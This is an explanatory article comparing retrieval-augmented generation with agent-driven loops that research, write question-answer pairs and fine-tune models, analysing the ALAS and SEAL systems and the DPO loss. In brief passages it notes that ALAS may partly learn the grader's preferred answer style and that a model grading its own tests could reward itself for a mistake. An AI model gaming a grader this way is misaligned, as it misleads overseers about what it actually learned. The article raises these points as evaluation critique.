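# Language models that update their own knowledge by research and fine-tuning, compared with retrieval-augmented generation

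## The knowledge cutoff and two ways past it

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of each next token depends on the model's weights, the numbers its developers set by training it on a very large collection of text. That collection contains nothing later than a certain date, called the model's knowledge cutoff. Developers typically train a model once, as Wang, Stoll and colleagues note in *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025), a survey of ways to add knowledge to models. The weights then go out of date as the world changes.

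There are two main ways to get later information into a model's answers. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves the weights unchanged. When a question arrives, a program fetches relevant text and places it in the model's prompt, the text that the model responds to. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this has become the default. The other way is to change the weights. In an automated update loop, an AI agent researches what is new, turns it into question-answer pairs and trains the model further on them. The new facts then become parametric knowledge, which the model can state from its weights alone.

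Newer models reduce the problem but don't remove it. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, 2026 with a June 2026 cutoff, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1*. Its predecessor, which came out on June 9, has a January cutoff, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a June 2026 cutoff for all four of the company's latest models, so by early December even those lacked about five months of events.

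### What happens when a question concerns later events

The cutoff is visible in test scores. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events of 2021–2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2 and searched for dates at which the average suddenly dropped. xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 on events until late 2024 and scored lower on later ones. The prompt told every model to write "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer, but some did so far more often than others. On events after each model's last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% and had an average score of 0.19.

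Harder questions do not seem to explain why models do worse after their cutoffs. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), error on forecasting questions jumped at each model's own cutoff (September 2024 for GPT-5.1, January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2), not at a shared calendar date. The models' average error rose from 0.11 before the cutoffs to 0.24 after them, while human forecasters did about equally well on both sets of questions (0.232 and 0.243).

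A wrong answer about a recent event can be outdated or invented. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by checking each answer against a dated list of everyone who has held a post. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, a Llama 2 model named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach; the right answer was Luis Enrique. For another club, it named someone who appears nowhere on the list of past coaches. In six small open models with cutoffs between 2022 and 2024, methods based on confidence or apparent correctness detected changed facts about as well as guessing. A classifier that reads the models' internal activations did much better, so the activations contain some information about whether a fact may have changed, even when the output does not show it.

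The cutoff is also less exact than a single date suggests. Anthropic lists both the date a model's training data end and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. GPT-OSS-120B has a declared cutoff of July 2024, but Pęzik and colleagues found that its scores dropped at September 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may also extend a few months past the stated date.

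### One changed default, followed through both routes

Suppose a Python library called Gridleaf reads spreadsheets. Through version 3, its `read` function fills blank cells with zero by default. Version 4, which comes out in September 2026, treats them as missing by default. The average of a column containing 10, a blank and 20 therefore changes from 10 to 15.

A model with a June 2026 cutoff will answer that Gridleaf fills blanks with zero, and code written on that assumption still runs. *LibEvoBench* (2026), a test of how well models track changes in real libraries, also describes how a model unaware of a change falls back on familiar function calls. Those calls still work, so no error message warns the user.

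Before any user asks a question, a RAG system splits Gridleaf's documentation, including the version 4 release note, into short passages and stores them in a searchable index. Some indexes match exact words, while others store each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks what `read` does with blank cells, the system searches the index and puts the best-matching passages in the prompt along with the question. The model can then answer "missing, since version 4" and link to the note. Its weights have not changed, so it goes back to the old answer if the note is removed from the prompt.

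*Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes an early, simple version of this pipeline. The system sent each question word for word to Google, downloaded the top 20 pages and cut them into six-sentence paragraphs. It ranked the paragraphs by similarity to the question and gave the model prompts that presented evidence, question and answer in that order. On a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, DeepMind's Gopher model answered 25.8% correctly without documents and 38.4% with the best version of the method. When given passages already known to be relevant, it reached 61.7%. Much of the remaining error therefore came from failing to find and choose the right text.

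A model can still write broken code when the right text is in its prompt. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the Gridleaf example with real libraries. They collected 270 changes from release notes published after the models' cutoffs and asked 11 models to write code using each one. When the prompt only described the change, 42.55% of the programs that used the change ran. Adding the full documentation raised the figure to 66.36%. The models included CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, which are small and now old, so current models would probably do better.

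This kind of pipeline, called one-shot RAG, searches once and then answers. It works poorly when the question does not resemble the text that answers it. A user might ask, "Why did my averages go up after I upgraded?", without mentioning blanks or defaults. A search agent, a model that decides for itself when and what to search, could look up which version is current, read the list of changes, notice the new default and search again for details. Tang and colleagues argue that the important difference is who controls the sequence. A fixed program that always searches three times is still a pipeline, while an agent chooses each search based on what it has just read and decides when to stop. This flexibility uses more time and tokens, and for simple questions a fixed pipeline may be more efficient and more reliable.

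The update loop uses the same release note, but before any user asks about it. An agent told to "find out what has changed in Gridleaf" searches the web and finds the note. It then writes question-answer pairs, such as "What does Gridleaf 4 do with blank cells by default?" with the answer "It marks them as missing", usually in several wordings. A training run adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. The loop then tests the model closed-book, meaning without search or supplied documents. If some answers are still wrong, the agent can write more pairs and train the model again, as a research system called ALAS does.

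If the training works, the model gives the new default without a search or a long prompt. But the answer comes without a link to the release note, and the loop has to run again if version 5 changes the default. The loop also requires either the model's weights or a training service from the developer, and users often have neither. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists web search as supported and fine-tuning as unsupported, so outsiders can use retrieval with that model but cannot run an update loop on it.

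### How training changes the weights

Most of the methods that an update loop can use build on the objective that trained the model in the first place. For a text made up of tokens u₁, u₂, …, the next-token loss is

L(Θ) = −Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where Θ stands for the weights and k is the number of earlier tokens that the model takes into account. (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the sum without the minus sign, as a quantity to maximize.) The loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. If the model puts a probability of 0.02 on "missing" in the sentence about Gridleaf's blank cells, that token adds 3.9 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.1. Training nudges the weights in whatever direction lowers the total.

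Continued pretraining applies this loss to more plain text, in this case the release note. It needs no question-answer pairs, but it trains the model to continue documents like the note, which is not quite the same as training it to answer questions about the note.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example prompts paired with the desired answers. The loss is the same, though developers usually compute it only on the answer tokens. SFT naturally suits an agent that writes question-answer pairs.

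LoRA does such training with fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. With small matrices of a typical size, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers for a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix instead of 16.8 million.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For Gridleaf, "missing" would be the preferred answer and "zero" the rejected one. Training widens the gap in probability between them, relative to the starting model, so it makes the outdated answer less likely as well as making the new one more likely.

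Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. In knowledge updating, the teacher is often the same model as the student but with the release note in its prompt, and the student has to produce the same outputs without the note. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than a single written answer.

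Knowledge editing changes selected weights to alter a stored fact. ROME, for example, finds the layers where a fact seems to be stored and calculates a change to one weight matrix there. Its successor, MEMIT, edits thousands of facts at once. Wang and colleagues list four tests for an edit: the model should give the new answer, still give it when the question is reworded, keep its answers to unrelated questions the same, and be able to reason from the new fact (in this case, to work out that the average is now 15).

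The same survey rates continued training well for handling large amounts of data, but poorly for cost and precise control. It rates editing well for cost and control, but poorly for handling large amounts of data. Retrieval rates well on all of these and is the only option that works on models whose weights are inaccessible. These ratings are the surveyors' judgments from early 2025, not the results of a head-to-head test.

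### Four measures and how to test them

Post-cutoff accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly when the answers became true or known only after its cutoff. Tang and colleagues recommend asking the same question closed-book (with no text supplied), with retrieved text, and with a passage known to contain the answer. For an update loop, the closed-book test has to be run both before and after training. Its questions must be worded differently from the training pairs, or the model could pass by repeating memorized sentences. Stated cutoffs are unreliable, so the safest test questions are about events after the model's release date.

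Even then, a closed-book test can miss knowledge the model has. In July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) found at least 20 models that knew about the reform. When asked which province an old address belongs to, with no date in the question, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised that rate to as much as 100%. A low closed-book score may therefore mean that the model defaults to the older fact, so testers should try questions with and without a date.

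Provenance is the link from an answer to the source that supports it. The basic test is whether the answer cites a source that backs it up. Passing this test does not show that the answer came from the source, since a model can attach a citation to something already in its weights. A stricter test removes the retrieved passage, or replaces it with one that contradicts it, and checks whether the answer changes. This test cannot be used on a model updated by fine-tuning, which has no retrieved passage to remove. A developer can record the training pairs and their sources, but tying an answer to one pair would take further experiments, such as retraining the model without that pair.

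An update loop does the research, writing and training up front, whether or not anyone ever asks about Gridleaf. RAG takes little work to index the note, but every question then adds search calls, longer prompts and waiting time. In one system that Tang and colleagues cite, a question took 0.35 seconds without retrieval, 3.08 with a single search and 27.18 with several rounds. A useful comparison of the resources each method uses has to state how many questions it assumes per update.

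Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge or skills when a model is trained on new data. To measure it, testers ask about unchanged facts before and after an update and rerun tests of general ability, ideally over many updates, because small losses can add up. For the Vietnamese reform, questions about places it didn't affect can serve as controls. Developers often limit forgetting with replay, which mixes old data into the new training. RAG avoids this forgetting because it doesn't change the model's weights, although a bad passage can still lead the model to answer incorrectly when it would otherwise have been right.

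### What different kinds of evidence can show

Much of the work on update loops consists of system demonstrations, in which the builders run the whole loop and report scores before and after. These can show that a loop works on the chosen topics, but they rarely show which part was responsible, because the research, the written questions and the training all changed together. Controlled experiments vary one part at a time, for example by training on the raw release note in one run and on question-answer pairs in another. They give better evidence about causes, but usually use small models and tidy data.

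In direct comparisons, researchers supply the same facts through training and through retrieval, then test both systems on the same questions. These comparisons come closest to settling which approach is more accurate, but only if both are set up competently, because a poorly tuned training run or a weak search engine can decide the result. Observing search-equipped models shows how retrieval performs in practice, including cases where the model missed an available answer, but provides no comparison with an updated model. Cost accounting adds up the price of computing, searches and tokens. Its conclusions depend on the assumed number of questions per fact and on prices that can change within months.

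## ALAS, a loop that researches, writes questions and fine-tunes

ALAS (Autonomous Learning Agent System), which Atreja described in August 2025, runs the whole update loop with very little human help. A user names a subject, such as recent Python releases. The system plans what to study, researches it on the web, writes question-answer pairs and fine-tunes GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on them. Another model grades the result, and the next round concentrates on what the fine-tuned model got wrong.

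Atreja reports that accuracy on questions about recent information rose from 15% to 90%. That figure needs scrutiny because the Python features it is based on came out before GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff.

ALAS improves its training data by changing what it studies, whereas the system in *Self-Adapting Language Models* trains the model to write more useful data.

### One round of the loop

Each round starts with a curriculum. The planning prompt gives a language model the subject and lists of the topics that the fine-tuned model has mastered, those it is weak on and those covered in earlier rounds. The planner returns new topics, each with a difficulty level, with priority for topics that suit concrete questions and practical exercises. For Gridleaf, the first curriculum might include "default settings of `read`" and "functions that version 4 removed".

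The prompt instructs the planner to prioritize weak topics but not to repeat a topic from an earlier round unless it adds a clearly marked advanced subtopic. These instructions conflict because a weak topic will usually be one the system has already covered.

For each topic, an agent then searches the web and turns what it finds into question-answer pairs, keeping the citations. The first Python round produced 10 topics with 10 pairs each. ALAS also balances the different kinds of question to within 10%, so that the training data are not mostly isolated facts.

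The system then cleans the data by removing boilerplate text, unusually long examples, and answers that contain unsafe content or personal information. When several questions mean the same thing, it keeps only one. "What does `read` do with blank cells?" and "How does `read` treat blanks by default?" would probably count as duplicates, so GPT-4.1 would be fine-tuned on the new default in only one of those wordings.

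ALAS does little to check whether an answer is true. It can reject citations to websites on a list of known poor sources, but it does not require several sources to agree. Atreja lists fact-checking and agreement between sources as future work. If the agent found a blog post that misdescribed Gridleaf 4, fine-tuning could train the mistake into the model's weights.

ALAS then runs supervised fine-tuning for one to three passes through the data. Atreja also tried stopping training early and slightly softening the target probabilities, but neither made much difference with such small datasets.

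A language model then grades the fine-tuned model's answers. Its instructions put factual correctness first, completeness second and clarity third. ALAS hides which model wrote each answer and shuffles the order of the options, which should reduce bias. People check a 5% sample of the grades, or two or three answers on a test of 50 questions.

If accuracy is still too low, ALAS builds preference pairs from the missed questions and trains the model on them with DPO. It leaves out rejected answers that are off-topic or obviously wrong, because such easy contrasts could teach the model the wrong lesson. The scores then go back to the planner, which writes the next curriculum.

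### What the training optimizes

Atreja's objective for an update has three parts. In outline, leaving out any weights on the terms, it is

L(Θ) = L_SFT(Θ) + L_DPO(Θ) + L_forget(Θ)

L_SFT is the next-token loss on the new answers, L_DPO is the loss on the preference pairs, and L_forget penalizes forgetting earlier knowledge.

The paper's step-by-step algorithm does not quite match this objective. It runs SFT, then DPO if accuracy is below a threshold, but has no step for the third term. Replay of question-answer pairs from earlier subjects appears only as something that "may mitigate forgetting" in future versions, so protection against forgetting seems to be more an aim than a working part of the system.

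The DPO term comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They started from an older method that trains a separate model to predict how highly people would rate an answer. That rating is the reward, r(x, y), for answer y to prompt x. The older method then trains the language model to maximize

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model from before this training. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

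This problem has an exact solution. The best model p* takes the reference model's probability for each answer and scales it up or down according to the reward:

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to express the reward in terms of the probabilities:

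r(x, y) = β log [p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

They also used a standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. That leaves a loss that needs no separate reward model:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [p(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

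averaged over all pairs. Here p is the model in training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose that after SFT on the Gridleaf pairs, the model still gives "zero" a probability of 0.6 and "missing" only 0.3. When DPO starts, the model and its reference are identical, so the expression in brackets is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training reverses the two probabilities, the loss falls to 0.41, with β at 0.5. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model orders wrongly compared with its reference. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate when they removed this weighting.

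The loss depends on the relative probabilities of the two answers, so it can fall even when the right answer becomes less likely. If "missing" dropped from 0.3 to 0.15 and "zero" dropped from 0.6 to 0.05, the loss would be 0.34, which is lower than in the successful case. The model would have learned to avoid "zero" without learning to answer "missing". This is a good reason to test the model again after DPO and to run SFT first, as ALAS does, because SFT directly raises the probability of the right answer.

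ALAS's printed version of the loss leaves out the reference model:

−log σ( β [ log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x) ] )

This version compares the two answers directly, so it trains the model to prefer "missing" to "zero" rather than to prefer it more than the starting model did. That might be a sensible target for correcting facts. However, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO uses the reference model to limit how far the trained model drifts from its starting point. Without the reference model, the formula behaves as if the starting model had found both answers equally likely. This removes another safeguard against unwanted changes in a system whose third term has no visible implementation.

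The formula may only be a shortcut in the paper's write-up. ALAS uses OpenAI's training service, so the loss that service computes would apply whatever formula the paper gives. Atreja typically sets β between 0.1 and 0.5.

DPO was also not designed for teaching facts. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Those tasks concern which of two acceptable outputs people prefer. Atreja says DPO brought "modest but consistent gains" in ALAS, but does not compare scores with and without it.

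### When the loop stops and which version it keeps

ALAS counts 90% accuracy as mastery. It stops when another round improves accuracy by less than 0.01, or one percentage point.

Each training run produces a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. ALAS adopts the new checkpoint only if it scores at least one percentage point higher than the current one on questions kept out of training. Its score must also not fall by more than a set amount on any "guarded" topic, such as the fundamentals of the subject. Otherwise, ALAS keeps the current checkpoint and adds the weak topics to the next curriculum.

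Fine-tuning can make a model worse, so it is sensible to have a rule that lets the system discard a bad update. But the one-point margin is too small for the tests Atreja used. On a 50-question test, one extra correct answer adds two points, so a checkpoint could replace a better one because of one lucky answer. A set of several hundred questions, or a larger required gain, would make the rule more reliable.

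How well the rule works also depends on which topics are guarded. If they cover only Python fundamentals, the rule would not detect a decline in chemistry or in following instructions. Atreja reports no scores on guarded topics and no tests of general ability before and after an update, so the results do not show whether ALAS made GPT-4.1 forget anything.

The printed algorithm leaves this rule out as well. It returns the newly trained model whether or not the model has improved.

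### Results on three subjects

Atreja tested ALAS on Python releases, software vulnerabilities and trends in academic research. The vulnerabilities came from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog that gives each known security flaw a number.

| Subject | Test questions | Before | After | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python 3.10–3.12 | 50 | about 15% | 90% | Two rounds |
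| Security vulnerabilities, 2024–25 | 40 | about 0–10% | about 85% | One round, with DPO |
| Academic trends, 2024–25 | 10 | "Poor (generic)" | 8 of 10 answers specific | Not stated in the results table |

The improvements on the tests for the first two subjects are far too large to be luck, though the exact final scores are uncertain. If the model answered 45 of 50 Python questions correctly, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 79% to 96%. If it answered 34 of 40 security questions correctly, the interval runs from about 71% to 93%.

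The paper's abstract reports that accuracy rose from 15% to 90% on average, but in the results those figures are for Python alone. The security scores are lower both before and after, and the academic test has no accuracy score. The introduction still contains "XX%" placeholders, so the paper seems to have come out unfinished.

The academic result is the weakest of the three because Atreja had no agreed correct answers and instead judged whether the responses were current and specific. By that standard, a confident answer naming an invented research trend and a plausible author might pass, and a cautious, accurate summary might fail.

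A more serious problem is that the paper is inconsistent about whether the model was tested on questions it had already seen. Atreja describes test questions that do not appear in the training data, but the printed algorithm scores the model on the question-answer pairs it has just trained on. If the reported figures came from that algorithm, the 90% score would mainly show that GPT-4.1 can memorize about a hundred answers.

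The DPO step makes this more important. The algorithm collects the questions the model missed, trains it on the correct answers and then returns the model without testing it again. The security score of 85% came after DPO. If the missed questions were among the 40 in the security test, the model had already been trained on the answers to some of the questions used to score it.

Even if the text is right that the test questions were separate, they would still resemble the training questions, because both sets cover the same subjects in a similar style. Atreja acknowledges this and calls for exams written independently of the system. Such an exam would show, for example, whether a model that has learned the new Gridleaf default can also find a bug caused by it.

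Agents can also help to write harder tests. For *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), one agent searched the live web and drafted questions. A second discarded sources that were not credible or covered widely known facts, and a third looked for shortcuts that would make a question easier than intended. Together they produced 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. Leading models answered fewer than 11% correctly without web tools, and fewer than half with them. These scores are not directly comparable with ALAS's because the questions require several steps of reasoning, but the Python test needed the same filtering of familiar facts.

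### The Python features were not new to GPT-4.1

GPT-4.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* model page gives the date as June 1. All three Python versions in the test came out earlier. The Python Developer's Guide's *Status of Python versions* lists these dates:

| Python version | First release | Time before or after the cutoff |
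|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | October 4, 2021 | 2 years and 8 months before |
| 3.11 | October 24, 2022 | 19 months before |
| 3.12 | October 2, 2023 | 8 months before |
| 3.13 | October 7, 2024 | 4 months after |

The Python questions covered features that predated the model's training cutoff. The features ALAS taught included pattern matching, added to the language in 2021, and the `except*` syntax for handling several errors at once, added in 2022.

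The second round concentrated on changes to the global interpreter lock (GIL) in Python 3.12. The GIL normally stops a Python program from running Python code on several processor cores at once. The change was probably the one that lets separate interpreters within one program each have their own lock, which the Python documentation describes in *What's New In Python 3.12*. At first, programmers could use this only through Python's C interface, so probably much less was written about it than about pattern matching, and GPT-4.1 might well have known little about it. That would explain some of the wrong answers, but hardly a score of 15% across three versions.

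The low score needs another explanation. The questions may have asked about obscure details, or the grader may have marked down correct answers for being incomplete. GPT-4.1 may also have known the facts but failed to use them when a question did not specify the version. Similarly, the models that Phan and Nguyen tested gave the old Vietnamese provinces until the question included a date.

Atreja writes that, on the security questions, DPO moved the model toward concise answers that put the details first. The grading instructions reward completeness and clarity as well as correctness, so part of the gain could come from learning the style of answer that the grader rewards. Separate scores for correctness and style would show whether it did, as would a breakdown by Python version. If GPT-4.1 failed on pattern matching about as often as on the lock changes, missing knowledge would be an unlikely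 cause of its errors.

However, Atreja also observed that without the web research step, the question-answer pairs were superficial or wrong about new features, and training on them did not improve accuracy. This suggests that the facts really were missing from the model that wrote the pairs. But Atreja gives no scores or examples for this test, so it is hard to weigh against the release dates.

The security questions provide better evidence because flaws that became public after June 2024 were new to GPT-4.1, and details such as the affected versions are hard to guess. But the test also covered flaws from the first five months of 2024, before the cutoff, and Atreja reports a single score for both years. The result suggests that ALAS can add post-cutoff facts to a model, but it isn't a reliable measure of how many.

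Python 3.13 would have made a cleaner test because it came out after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff. It was also released ten months before Atreja described ALAS, so there was plenty of time for documentation to appear.

### The missing comparison with retrieval

Atreja discusses RAG as an alternative to ALAS but reports no accuracy for it, so the paper does not show which approach answers more of the 50 Python or 40 security questions correctly. Atreja reasonably argues that a strong RAG system can answer many current questions, but that it responds more slowly, needs outside access and does not improve the model.

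The comparison would have been easy to run because ALAS had already found the relevant pages and stored their citations. Atreja could have put those pages in the original GPT-4.1's prompt and asked the same questions. An even simpler test would put all 100 question-answer pairs from the first Python round into the prompt. Pairs of ordinary length would fill only a small fraction of the roughly one million tokens GPT-4.1 accepts. If the original model then scored 90% or more, fine-tuning would have brought no gain in accuracy over prompting, though it would still avoid the need to process the pairs every time.

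Atreja gives no numbers for the other comparisons either, saying only that several rounds work better than one and that ALAS approaches the quality of training data written by human experts. These descriptions do not show how much the research, the repeated rounds or DPO contributed to the final scores.

After training, the model answers without searching, but it still has to generate the answer, so Atreja exaggerates in calling answers instantaneous. Atreja's claim that they are also available offline is wrong for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI offers the model and its fine-tuned versions only through its API, a service that programs reach over the internet. Offline answers would require an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

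### Repeating the experiment

No one appears to have independently replicated ALAS. Related systems have different aims. *Athanor* (2026), for example, has agents research post-training, the stage after a model's original training. That is a broader task than keeping a model's facts up to date, so success at it would not confirm Atreja's results.

Outsiders will soon be unable to repeat the original experiment. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, on May 7, 2026, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to start. Since July 2, only customers who have used a fine-tuned model within the previous 60 days have been able to start new training jobs, and they will lose that ability on January 6, 2027. OpenAI says it will shut down GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions eight days later.

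The design could still run on an open-weight model, because Atreja built the system from interchangeable parts. Atreja suggests open models and LoRA as ways to reduce the high cost of training large models through an API. But switching models would mean measuring the scores again, because another model would start with different knowledge and might learn differently from the same pairs.

Anyone who used ALAS to teach GPT-4.1 about new vulnerabilities will lose that fine-tuned model in the January shutdown. They can keep the question-answer pairs, but they will have to train another model on them and test it. Someone who stored the same pages in a search index can connect the index to a new model without any training.

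## Models trained to write their own training data

ALAS can change what it studies, but it always writes its question-answer pairs with the same prompts. *Self-Adapting Language Models*, by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs), a system that tries to teach a language model to write better training data. The model reads a passage and writes training data for its own update, called a self-edit. The system trains a copy of the model on the self-edit and rewards the model if the copy then answers questions about the passage better. In MIT News' *Teaching large language models to absorb new knowledge*, Zweiger compares a good self-edit to a study sheet with the right length and variety.

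### How SEAL learns to write

SEAL has two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop turns a passage into an updated model. Suppose the passage is the Gridleaf 4 release note. The prompt asks the model to list implications of the note, which can include plain restatements. It might write:

- "Gridleaf 4 treats blank cells as missing by default."
- "Column averages in Gridleaf 4 no longer count blank cells as zeros."
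- "Code written for Gridleaf 3 may give different averages after an upgrade."

Each line becomes a separate training text, as does the note itself. SEAL trains a copy of the model on these texts for ten epochs, using LoRA and the ordinary next-token loss. The copy then answers questions about the note without the note in its prompt, and GPT-4.1 marks each answer right or wrong against a reference answer.

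The outer loop uses these scores to train the model to write better self-edits. For each passage, the model writes five self-edits. Because results vary from run to run, SEAL trains and tests three copies of the model on each self-edit and averages their scores. It keeps the best self-edit and discards all the copies. After 50 passages, it fine-tunes the original model on the 50 winners, with the passage as the prompt and the winning self-edit as the desired answer. This step is meant to teach the model how to write about a passage, not the facts in it. The researchers ran two such rounds.

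This procedure is a simple form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a higher reward. The direction in which the weights should move is approximately

∇L(Θ) ≈ −(1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ∇ log P(SEᵢⱼ | Cᵢ; Θ)

where N is the number of passages, M is the number of self-edits per passage, SEᵢⱼ is the j-th self-edit for passage Cᵢ, and rᵢⱼ is its reward. The reward is 1 for a winner and 0 for the rest. Terms with a reward of 0 disappear, and what remains is the gradient of the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the winners. That is why SEAL can fine-tune on its best self-edits and still be doing reinforcement learning. The researchers also tried two more elaborate algorithms, PPO and GRPO, but found the training unstable.

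The reward depends on the model that wrote the self-edit, although the formula treats the reward as fixed. A self-edit that helped an earlier version of the model may do little for the current one, so SEAL writes and tests new self-edits in each round instead of reusing old scores.

### The closed-book experiment

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights. The passages came from SQuAD, a 2016 collection of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia articles. The test used 974 questions about 200 passages that the writer had not been trained on. In one version, the model learned a single passage and then answered questions about it. In the other, it learned all 200 passages in one training run, with five self-edits for each, and then answered all the questions.

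| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages at once |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. Adding implications written by the model improved results, and reinforcement learning added another 7.3 points, or about 71 more correct answers, in the single-passage test. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1's data in that test is only about seven answers, so the result is better described as a tie, which is still impressive because SEAL's model is much smaller.

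An expanded version of the paper came out in September 2025, according to VentureBeat's *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL* (2025). An October summary, SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), lists 200-passage scores of 58.2% for SEAL and 59.4% for GPT-4.1's data, evidently from the new version. SEAL's score had risen by more than 14 points, but it no longer led. According to one reader's notes on *Self-Adapting Language Models*, SEAL also scored lower than a method called Generative Adapter in the single-passage test. Generative Adapter uses a trained network to produce the added weights directly from the text, without writing training data.

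A more basic limit of the experiment as a guide to updating is that SQuAD is old. The original model answered almost a third of the questions without any passage, so it already knew some of the facts. The results show that self-edits help a model answer more questions about a text, but not how well SEAL teaches facts from after the cutoff or replaces an old fact, such as Gridleaf's previous default, with a new one.

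### The wording of the prompt

The researchers also tried instructions that asked for self-edits in other forms, such as longer lists of implications, several rewrites of the passage, or question-answer pairs. The table shows single-passage accuracy.

| Instruction | Before reinforcement learning | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
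| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage in several ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Write question-answer pairs | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

Adding the word "long" to the prompt raised accuracy more than two rounds of reinforcement learning with the original prompt did. SEAL may have improved partly by learning to write more, and in the paper's example, the self-edits do become more detailed with training. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the "very long" prompt had lower accuracy than the "long" one before training.

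Reinforcement learning helped with every prompt. The paper reports gains of roughly 6 to 11 points in all cases, although the "long" prompt gained only 2.5 points over two rounds. The best result, 55.6%, came from combining a good prompt with reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 wrote its data with the basic prompt, so a better prompt would probably raise its 46.3%.

The researchers chose the training settings in these experiments, but in a separate test they let a small Llama model choose them. The test used ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. The model picked the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the number of passes over the training data and the ways of varying the examples. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its choices (29 of 40) led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. The test covered only eight puzzles,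 which the researchers had selected because a good human-chosen setup could solve them.

### The cost of the reward, forgetting and the missing steps

SEAL's reward takes a lot of computation because the system has to fine-tune and test a model to calculate it. Each evaluation takes about 30 to 45 seconds. One round requires 750 of them (50 passages, five self-edits per passage and three runs per self-edit), which took about six hours on two Nvidia H100 chips. Most of this computation is needed only while the model is learning to write self-edits. After that, a new passage requires only a self-edit and a training run.

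A model that keeps up with the news has to learn from one passage after another. Zweiger and colleagues simulated this with eight successive updates, testing the model on all the earlier passages after each update. Accuracy on those passages gradually fell, though the model did not collapse completely. SEAL's reward depends only on the current passage, so its training does not encourage the model to retain what it learned from earlier ones.

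Pari told VentureBeat that reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. That may not help SEAL much, because it uses reinforcement learning to write better training data but still learns the facts through fine-tuning.

SEAL is also only part of an update loop. It starts with a passage that someone has chosen, so it doesn't detect that Gridleaf has changed, search for the release note or check whether a source is reliable. To train the model to write self-edits, someone has to supply questions with correct answers for the training passages. After that, the model can write a self-edit about a new release note without any questions, but a developer still needs a test to find out whether the update worked.

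The researchers suggest that a model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in its prompt, which would let SEAL train on ordinary documents. But a model that misread the release note might put the same mistake into both the self-edit and the test, and then reward itself for learning it.

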